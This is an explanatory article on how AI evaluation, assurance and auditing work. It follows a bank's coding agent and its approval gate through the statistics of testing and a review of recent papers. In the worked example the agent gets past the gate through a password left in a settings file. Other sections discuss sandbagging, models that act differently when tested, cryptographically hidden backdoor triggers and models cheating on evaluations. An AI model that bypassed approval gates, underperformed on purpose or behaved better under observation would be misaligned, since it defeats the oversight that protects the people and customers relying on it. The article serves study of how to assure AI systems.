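# Evaluation, Assurance and Auditing of AI: What Each Can Establish About a Deployed System

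## What evaluation, assurance and auditing mean

Evaluation, assurance and auditing are ways of finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system does what its makers claim, and whether it is safe enough to use. An evaluation measures some property of an AI model, a system or the organisation behind it, most often by giving the system tasks and scoring what it does. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, provided to someone who must rely on that system. Engineers usually provide it through an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. In an audit, a qualified party systematically compares claims, systems or practices with evidence or a standard.

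Finance, food production and consumer goods have relied on outside checks of this sort for decades. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these industries. They think publishing more information would not be enough to fix this, because much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

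Suppose a bank licenses a coding agent, which is an AI company's language model running inside software that lets it read and edit the bank's code and run commands. The bank's engineers will give it maintenance work, some of it on the payments software that moves customers' money. The bank mainly worries that the agent might change the payments software in a way no engineer has approved. So it builds an approval gate, which holds back every change to that software until a named engineer accepts it. The bank also logs every command the agent runs. Before the agent starts work, the bank's risk committee wants to know whether this arrangement is safe enough.

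### How the three fit together

Brundage and colleagues define the terms most carefully. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems and of the organisations that operate them, so even an interview with a security officer can count. Most people who speak of "evals" mean only behavioural evaluations, which draw conclusions solely from a system's inputs and outputs. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Assessment covers evaluation, verification or both, whether rigorous or informal.

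An audit is one kind of assessment, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI audit" for an audit by a third party that has deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

At the bank, an evaluator runs the agent on test tasks and reports what happened. Someone, probably in the bank's own risk department, then writes the assurance case, using those results, the design of the gate and the engineers' working rules to argue that the agent is safe enough for this job. An outside auditor then checks the test results, the argument, or whether the bank's staff do what the argument assumes they do.

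In practice, the order is less strict. Auditors can run evaluations themselves, and they can audit a company that never wrote an assurance case. But they need something to audit against. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before release, an auditor can verify the claim, but outsiders will learn almost nothing from it. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against laws and industry practice as well as the companies' own statements.

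The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes much the same sequence but calls it third-party assessment rather than auditing. An outsider who wants to confirm a developer's own assessment can re-run the tests, examine whether they measure what the developer says they measure, or review all the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. The Forum says its account does not cover broader auditing practices.

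### Where usage differs

The word "assurance" came into AI from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and accountants still define it strictly. Under their international standard for this kind of work, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for what is being assessed.

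Assurance has two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest a material misstatement. The standard excludes audits of historical financial information, which have their own standards. A strict accountant would therefore say that the bank's outside examiner produces an assurance report, and would use "audit" only for an examination of the bank's books.

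The UK government uses "assurance" as an umbrella term. Its guide defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. The techniques it lists range from risk assessment and bias audits to formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof. Under this definition, evaluation is a stage of assurance and an audit is one of several techniques. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts firms that build or deploy AI among those who can carry out assurance, and treats auditing as one specialism within a wider profession. A vendor who tells the bank that its agent "has been through assurance" could therefore mean an independent opinion or a risk assessment by its own staff.

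Engineers base assurance on an explicit argument. Brundage and colleagues define safety cases as "structured arguments supported by evidence that justify the safety of a system". A reader with enough expertise can challenge each step of a safety case's reasoning, whereas the reader of an accountant's report has to trust a signatory who followed a professional standard.

People use the word "audit" even more loosely. In *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen complains that people in the field often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (trying to make a system misbehave in order to test it), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. In a May 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen remarked that the audience had already heard two or three definitions of an audit that day, including checks on computer chips and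 checks on corporate practice.

Bogen's remedy is to ask how broad an assessment's question is and how independent the assessor is. Breadth and independence are often hard to combine, because outsiders with no tie to a company are free to criticise it but seldom get the access they need. If the bank hires a security firm to spend a week trying to trick the agent into misbehaving, the result is a useful outside evaluation. Calling it an audit would wrongly suggest that the firm had compared its findings with a claim or a standard.

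### What can be examined

Much confusion about test results comes from uncertainty over what was tested. The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. The system is the model plus the instructions, tools and safeguards that the vendor ships with it. The deployed system is the model as people actually use it, with its prompts, tools, memory, safeguards and monitoring, together with its users and operators. At the bank, it includes the approval gate and the engineers behind it. A test can also cover the organisations involved, which here are the AI company, which can alter the model, and the bank, which decides who may approve a change.

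Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. The bank would make this error if it judged its gate by the bare model's high score on a public benchmark. A test of the gate, in turn, wouldn't reveal that an engineer approves fifty changes a day without reading them. Even an examination of the whole product can be too narrow, because thieves can steal a model's weights and a company can misuse a model internally, even if no customer ever uses it.

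Developers sometimes give evaluators a variant of the model with few safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Customers use a version with its safeguards on. A result for one variant may not hold for the other, so careful evaluators state which variant they tested.

What an evaluator can examine depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access falls between the two and may include the model's written reasoning steps.

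The bank, as an ordinary customer, has black-box access to the model and full access to its own gate, logs and staff. Its auditor is limited to the same access. Brundage and colleagues propose audits only for developers of frontier AI, but they say that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The bank's own diligence cannot replace that audit of the model.

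### What can be claimed

Claims about an AI system differ in kind, and evidence for one kind may be worthless for another.

| Kind of claim | At the bank | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent is unable to get a change past the gate, even when told to try | Tests in which evaluators push the agent as hard as they can |
| Propensity | The agent does not try to get past the gate during ordinary work | Many routine tasks, with a record of everything it attempts |
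| Working of a safeguard | The gate stops every unapproved change, whoever makes it | Attacks on the gate, by the agent and by people |
| Conduct of a company | Engineers read each change before they approve it | Logs, interviews, samples of past approvals |
| Acceptable risk | The remaining danger is small enough for the bank to go ahead | All of the above, plus a limit that the bank has set |

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. An agent that cannot get past the gate is safe whatever its tendencies, at least until the vendor improves it, while one that can but never tries is safe for as long as that tendency lasts.

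Claims of inability and claims about propensity also fail for different reasons. A claim of inability depends on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into prompting, tools and further training to bring out everything the model can do. A capable model will look weak if evaluators put in too little effort, or if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Claims about propensity are more exposed to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in deployment.

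The procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes for its members involves several of these kinds of claim. Developers first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold connected with severe harm. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The procedure has no separate stage for propensity but includes it under safeguards, as the claim that training has reduced the model's harmful outputs.

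### From a test result to an acceptable risk

Suppose the bank's evaluator gives the agent 400 routine tasks in a copy of the bank's code. In two of them the agent tries to write directly to the payments software, and the gate stops it both times. The evaluator then runs 60 tests in which it tells the agent to get past the gate by any means. The agent succeeds in six, always by using a password that an engineer had left in a settings file. The bank removes the password, the evaluator repeats the 60 tests, and the agent fails in all of them.

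The argument from test results to "safe enough" has four steps: the observed result, the property tested, the property in deployment, and acceptable risk. The observed result is what happened in the test runs, and it is hard to dispute if the logs are accurate.

The property tested here is the agent's inability to defeat the gate. The test has construct validity if it measures that property. It may not if the scoring program checked only the payments folder, because the agent could have altered a shared library that the payments software loads. It may also fall short if every run used the same wording and a different wording would have worked. In higher-stakes testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an exam on pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking contest may measure skill at puzzles. Even with a sound test, 60 failures do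 not prove that the agent would fail every time, and statistics are needed to work out how much they do prove.

The property in deployment is the same inability during ordinary work. The step from the test to deployment is called transfer, and it can fail for many reasons. The test copy of the code may lack passwords that are in the live version. Engineers who know an evaluation is under way may read changes more carefully than they will in their third month with the agent. The vendor may replace the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the surrounding software and users' behaviour all keep changing.

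Acceptable risk needs facts that no test of the agent can supply. Suppose the bank expects to give the agent 2,000 tasks a month. If it goes on trying to bypass approval in two tasks out of 400, that is

2,000 × 2/400 = 10 attempts a month.

Suppose also that the bank's records show the gate failing once in every 1,000 unapproved changes. Then the bank should expect 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 unapproved changes to get past the gate each month, or about one every eight years. If the risk committee's limit is one every five years, the agent passes.

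That calculation relies on the gate's record with human programmers who forgot to ask for approval. People forget at random, but an agent that searches for a way through the gate will find the openings, as it found the password. The gate could therefore fail against the agent far more often than once in 1,000 attempts, and 60 runs are too few to rule that out.

In assurance cases, this is called a defeater: a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument, which the author must either answer or openly accept as a residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common faults in safety reasoning includes a similar one, overconfidence about what an adversary cannot do, as well as treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The limit of one unapproved change in five years is a judgement about how much harm the bank may risk with its customers' money, and someone with the authority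 to make that judgement has to take responsibility for it.

### What each could sign

The evaluator can vouch for the observed result and, if the test is a good one, for the property tested. An honest statement names the version, the setting and the count:

> "We ran the agent (version and settings attached) 60 times between 2 and 13 March on a copy of the bank's code from which the bank had removed one exposed password. We instructed the agent to get past the approval gate, and it did not succeed in any run."

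The author of the assurance case has to travel the rest of the chain, and can do so only on conditions:

> "We conclude that unapproved changes will reach the payments software less than once in five years, provided the vendor does not change the model and engineers read each change before they approve it. We accept as a residual risk that our failure rate for the gate comes from human error."

Those conditions give an auditor something to check. The accountants' standard has useful advice on how. Evidence that an examiner obtains directly, for instance by watching a control operate, is generally more reliable than an answer to a question about it, and a larger quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality. So the auditor would sit with the engineers as they approve changes, and would draw a sample from the logs instead of accepting the bank's summary. After six months of records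 the auditor could sign, with reasonable assurance:

> "In our opinion, the bank fairly states, in all material respects, that an engineer read and approved every change the agent made to the payments software between 1 April and 30 September before the change went live."

With limited assurance, the auditor says only, "On the work we did, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank's statement is materially wrong." A member of the public might not notice the difference, but a regulator should, because an auditor can give limited assurance after examining rather little. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible.

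An auditor could also sign a limited opinion on the assurance case itself. A model opinion in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text states that a company has properly prepared a financial forecast according to stated criteria. It does not cover whether the forecast will come true. An assurance case is also a forecast, so the auditor can say that the bank built its argument by an accepted method and from genuine evidence, but the agent may still do something later that nobody foresaw.

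The accountants say that a practitioner who reports on a process ordinarily covers only the period examined and gives no conclusion about whether the process will keep working. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors actually do. They propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when one of those assumptions stops being true. For the bank, the opinion could then expire on the day the vendor ships a new model, which may be well before the auditor's next visit.

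## What mathematics says about inference from tests

One failure in a test proves that a system can fail, but no number of passes proves that it can't, because the next run may fail. The bank's six breaches in 60 runs proved that its gate was open. It is harder to infer from the 60 clean runs after the repair how often the agent might still get through.

### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose the agent has the same probability p of getting past the gate in every run, and that the runs are independent, so that knowing the result of one gives no help in predicting another. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a perfect record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that luck has a chance of only 5%, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

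(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one evaluator in twenty would see no failures. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular agent's failure rate is below 3/n.

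For the bank, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/60, or 5%. The bank expects about ten attempts a month to bypass approval. If 5% succeeded, an unapproved change would reach the payments software about every two months, but the risk committee allows only one in five years. The bank would expect about 600 attempts in five years, so it would need a success rate below 1 in 600. Testing alone could support that only after about 1,800 clean runs.

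AI companies face a much larger gap between testing and use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Even at a million uses a day, a failure too rare to appear in such a test could occur many times daily.

| Clean independent runs | Failure rate not yet ruled out | Failures at a million uses a day |
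|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every three years or so |

The right-hand column gives the largest number of failures consistent with the test results. The real number may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish between the two.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

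Aviation faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software meets such a standard. They thought the standard itself was reasonable, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

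Their analysis is Bayesian, which means that an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Take an observer who knows nothing in advance and has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Even odds for a billion hours would require observing a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

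Engineers can make software more reliable by continuing to find and fix faults, but progress slows as they go. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command and control system whose engineers did this. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the estimated time to the next failure less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

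Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that engineers would need an impractical amount of testing whether they treated the software as a black box or modelled its internal structure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that Butler and Finelli were among those who shared their concern at the time.

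Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. They said that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and that they had never set a fixed number, contrary to a common reading. Cheaper computing had also made very long simulated tests feasible. In their view, the doubt is then about the test harness, which runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct.

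Their point applies well to language models. At one run a second, three billion runs would take 95 years, but a company running 1,000 copies in parallel could finish in five weeks. No group of people could read three billion outputs, so an automatic judge would have to score them. If the judge can't detect some kind of failure, it will miss every instance of it, however many outputs it scores.

### What the calculation assumes

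The rule of three holds only if the runs are independent, the evaluator samples them from the same distribution as runs in deployment, and the system stays the same.

The assumption that test runs are independent is easily violated. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 prompts, each repeated 100 times, and the prompt almost entirely determines whether the model fails. The evaluator then has about 100 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that means up to 30,000 failures a day instead of 300. If the bank's evaluator used one wording for all 60 runs and the agent reacted in the same way each time, the 60 runs provide little more evidence than a single clean run, which rules out only failure rates above 95%.

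After any change to the system, earlier runs may no longer count. The bank can't combine the 54 runs that the gate withstood before the password was removed with the 60 that came afterwards, because the two sets tested different arrangements. Littlewood and Strigini were especially worried about repairs, because an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time again. A vendor that ships a new model every month restarts the count every month, unless someone can show that the old results carry over.

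The remaining assumption, that tests resemble use, causes the most trouble for AI. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate how software would perform in one environment from tests in another.

### A trigger that tests rarely meet

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input has a certain feature, which researchers call a trigger, and that one test in a million has it. The chance that a suite of 10,000 tests includes the trigger at least once is

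1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If a system fails on one input in a million, about 99 out of 100 suites of 10,000 randomly drawn tests will trigger no failure. An evaluator would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

If the trigger is just as rare in use, a system used a million times a day will fail about once a day. But the trigger may be far more common in use. At the bank, it might be a real customer's account number, which the engineers remove from almost every test file. If one live task in five contained an account number, the system would fail 200,000 times a day. The evaluator would still be right that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 on tasks like those in the test suite, but that rate wouldn't apply to the bank's live work.

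Such a trigger can arise without anyone planting it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. The trigger could also be any sign that the model is not being tested, and some models do recognise tests.

### Two claims of impossibility

Srivastava's paper and Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) formalize this worry as theorems. Both are preprints, and the headline claim of each is stronger than some of its mathematics supports.

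Srivastava studies what he calls latent context conditioning. The model contains a hidden yes-or-no variable that is "yes" only when the trigger is present. On all other inputs the model behaves exactly like a safe one, and on triggered inputs its outputs never match the safe model's. The trigger appears with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who draws m tests at random and estimates the harm in deployment will, in the worst case, be wrong on average by at least

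(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

To prove this, Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one whose harm in deployment differs by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test includes the trigger, and the evaluator sees the same outputs from both models. Any single estimate must then be far from the truth for at least one of them. For the trigger in the example above, ε is one in a million, m is 10,000 and δ is one in five. If triggered inputs always cause harm and others never do, the error is at least 0.2/4 × 0.99, or about five percentage points. The theorem is sound, and it adds to the simple calculation a proof that no statistical method can make up for sampling test inputs from the wrong distribution.

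Real evaluators follow up suspicious answers as well as sampling at random. For these adaptive evaluators, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random across all possible inputs, so that each new question has the same chance ε of hitting it, however the evaluator chooses. The guaranteed error is then (εL/4) × (1 − mε). This bound is far smaller than the earlier one because it contains ε in place of δ. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error is a quarter of one millionth. An evaluator who always reported zero risk would be wrong by about one in a million on average, which is an excellent estimate for most purposes. The theorem therefore gives little support to the abstract's claim that "no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk" for such models. Srivastava concedes in a remark that a trigger scattered in this way can't be both rare in testing and common in use.

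Srivastava restores the large gap using cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Srivastava builds a model that misbehaves only on inputs that pass a check based on such a function. Whoever holds the key can make every deployment input pass, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of finding one that does. The proof also requires that the evaluator can't compute the function even in the easy direction, because anyone who could would be able to construct inputs that pass. A long secret password would have much the same effect. The result is relevant to sabotage, in which someone has built the check into the model and also controls what it receives in use. The bank's engineers type ordinary requests and don't hold the key, so their inputs would almost never pass the check.

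Srivastava's case for inspecting a model's internals is weaker. He gives samples of real deployment inputs to the white-box evaluator but not the black-box evaluator, who could use them to run the model and score the results. His formula for correcting for an imperfect internal detector is also wrong. If the detector never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the triggered inputs, the formula doubles the estimated harm of a triggered input. Neither problem affects the theorem about random testing.

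Santos-Grueiro asks whether test results can reveal how a model is disposed to behave in every situation. He uses "normative indistinguishability" for the case where two models with different dispositions produce identical results under a given evaluation. His theorem assumes that the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions, that models can condition their behaviour on signs of being tested, and that there are two models that behave identically in all the observed interactions and differently elsewhere. He concludes that the evaluation can't tell those two models apart. To prove this, he writes the probability of each observed conversation as a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses, and shows that every factor is the same for both models.

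The conclusion is almost a restatement of the third assumption. The proof doesn't use the model's awareness of testing, and would apply equally to a model that was unaware of tests but had untested inputs. Santos-Grueiro says he doesn't intend a "universal impossibility result", but he concludes that verifying alignment can't rely exclusively on a model's inputs and outputs. That follows if the claim being verified covers every possible situation. The bank needs only the much weaker claim that the agent's failure rate in the bank's own work is low enough. Random tests drawn from that work can support this claim without showing what the agent would do anywhere else.

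Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. Guardrails are always visible in testing. One agent avoids lava with or without them, while the other takes a risky shortcut whenever they are scarce. Across 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When Santos-Grueiro removed the guardrails from half of the layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

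Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was deployed. It printed the correct label every time with the original instructions, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases with reworded ones. He interprets the drop as the model switching policy in about 84% of cases, but in two thirds of the 2,880 cases it printed no valid label. The experiment shows that someone can build such a switch with only about 1,500 training examples, but it gives little reason to think that one would appear when nobody trains for it.

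The most useful result in the paper is a corollary that limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, measured in nats, that everything the model can observe carries about whether it is in a test or in use. Then the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the largest possible difference is 10 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore reduce the largest possible difference by making tests harder to recognise, for instance by replaying genuine requests. The bound is much less helpful for rare failures, because guaranteeing a difference below one in a million would require keeping I below half a trillionth.

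### Learning more than the count of passes

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs, but evaluators usually know more than that. Bayesian inference lets them include that knowledge in a prior. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer who, before any testing, gives a system even odds of surviving b hours will, after t₀ clean hours, give it even odds of surviving a further b + t₀ hours. To claim even odds of surviving a million hours after a thousand clean hours of testing, the observer must have given it even odds of surviving 999,000 hours before the test. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the reasons for the prior.

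A company's record isn't strong evidence that its next product will succeed. If a development method has produced n products, all successful, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance between pieces of software. They thought that combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

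Evaluators can also run more of their tests on the tasks that matter most. Suppose these are the 1% of the agent's tasks that touch the payments software. A suite of 10,000 tests drawn in proportion to use would include about 100 of them, and 100 clean runs would still allow a failure rate as high as 3% on those tasks. If the evaluator gives half of the suite to payments tasks, the limit for them falls to 0.06%, while the limit for everything else only rises from 0.03% to 0.06%. Evaluators call this stratified sampling. It works well when they know which groups of inputs to separate, but it doesn't help with a trigger that nobody has thought of.

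Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the system fail. Finding one is enough to show that the system can fail. But if the search finds none, an evaluator can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate, because the inputs aren't a random sample. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss real ones by covering the wrong inputs or stopping too early.

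Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a dangerous answer. A query that produced a safe answer once might still produce a dangerous one 1 time in 10,000, so this estimate lets them distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. Small probabilities matter when a system has many users. If 10,000 users each send a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 63%.

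To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small evaluation set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Then they extend the line to estimate the score that, for example, only one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert that score back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

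They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within that range 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method improves on counting passes, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision.

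Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, so applying the method to billions of queries means extrapolating further than they tested. If a model behaves exactly like a safe one until a trigger appears, queries without the trigger will produce no near misses to extrapolate from.

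Evidence from inside the model, or from what surrounds the agent, can avoid some of the limits of evidence from the agent's behaviour. The obvious step for the bank is to add a second safeguard, but Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that the two will fail independently, because separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If two checks each miss one bypass attempt in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. Suppose instead that 1% of attempts are difficult, and each check misses a random tenth of those and none of the others. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times more than if they failed independently.

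The bank could also try to show that the gate has no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the probability that a system is faultless, its "probability of perfection", from a low failure rate. If the bank has good grounds to be 99% sure that the gate is faultless, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 1%, however many times the agent tries. Nobody could make that argument for a large language model today, but it may be realistic for a gate made of a few dozen lines of code that engineers can inspect or even verify by mathematical proof. The proof would cover only a formal description of the gate, so it would not rule out a password left in a settings file or an engineer who approves changes without reading them.

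## Behavioural evaluations of current models

The rule of three relies on a count of failures, so it assumes that every run was scored correctly. Evaluators of current AI models can no longer assume that. In June 2026, evaluators derived three estimates of one model's ability from the same set of test runs, and the highest was more than twenty times the lowest. The estimates differed only in how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated.

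### How an evaluation is run

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the usual test for dangerous capabilities into four steps. Evaluators list ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it succeeds, they trigger a response, such as withholding the model until its developer has dealt with the risk. The bank's evaluator followed these steps on a small scale. The harm was an unapproved change, the task was to get past the gate in a copy of the code, and the response was to remove the password.

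To do such tasks, a model needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives it tools, passes it the results of each action and keeps track of what it has done.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tests agents on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The evaluators first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each task in a separate, larger test set six times, with limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Software and people search the roughly 1,000 runs for cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious ones. The evaluators also check whether the model ran out of tokens.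 In theory the runs take about a day, but METR usually needs one to two weeks because equipment breaks and tasks need repair.

Someone then has to compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI itself. No test measures that ability directly, so the comparison always includes a judgement about how far success on the tasks implies it.

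### What success and failure prove

If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks like that one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A failure doesn't give an upper bound in the same way, because the model might have succeeded with better elicitation.

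Their clearest example is a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, programming errors that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a different harness, the model exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts. The 5% figure was accurate for the original harness, but it would have been far too low as an estimate of what an attacker could do with the model.

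Treating a model's failure as evidence of safety therefore requires a separate argument that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think such an argument is possible, at least in principle, when the danger is that people misuse the model, because evaluators then only need to be better than attackers at getting results from it. A developer can give evaluators an advantage, such as permission to train the model for the dangerous task or access to a version without safety training. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and evaluators may never match a hostile state.

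They are much more pessimistic about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human knew how to bring out. Evaluators can train a model to show skills that people already have examples of, but not a kind of attack that nobody has yet discovered.

Evaluators also learn little from a model's failures if they chose the wrong task. A failure is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the task before it can cause the real harm. Suppose the bank's agent can't defeat the gate but can write such a plausible description of a harmful change that an engineer approves it. Evaluators would learn nothing about that route from sixty failed attempts on the gate. Barnett and Thiergart call the assumption that a task meets this condition "proxy task validity". They want developers to justify it in writing, along with the assumptions that the developers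 have found all the relevant threats and adequately elicited the model's abilities.

Companies also use evaluations to get early warning about their next model. They test for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the skills appear in that order, with enough time between them for the company to test again and respond. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that either condition holds.

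They conclude that evaluators, however thorough, can't overcome these limits within the current approach. That seems too strong for modest claims about misuse. An evaluator can increase the effort in stages and see whether the score levels off. A plateau gives some reason to think that attackers with similar means would do no better, though a cleverer method could still raise the score.

A model's score may keep rising as its token budget grows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which reports the result, notes that performance was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

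Models have become good enough at cheating in tests that even passing one may not show that a model has the capability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote before this change, assumed that it did.

### The time horizon

The June 2026 dispute over scoring concerned the time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced to express AI ability in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The paper put this at about 110 minutes for frontier models such as OpenAI's o3.

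To find it, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Then it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. One way to write that curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

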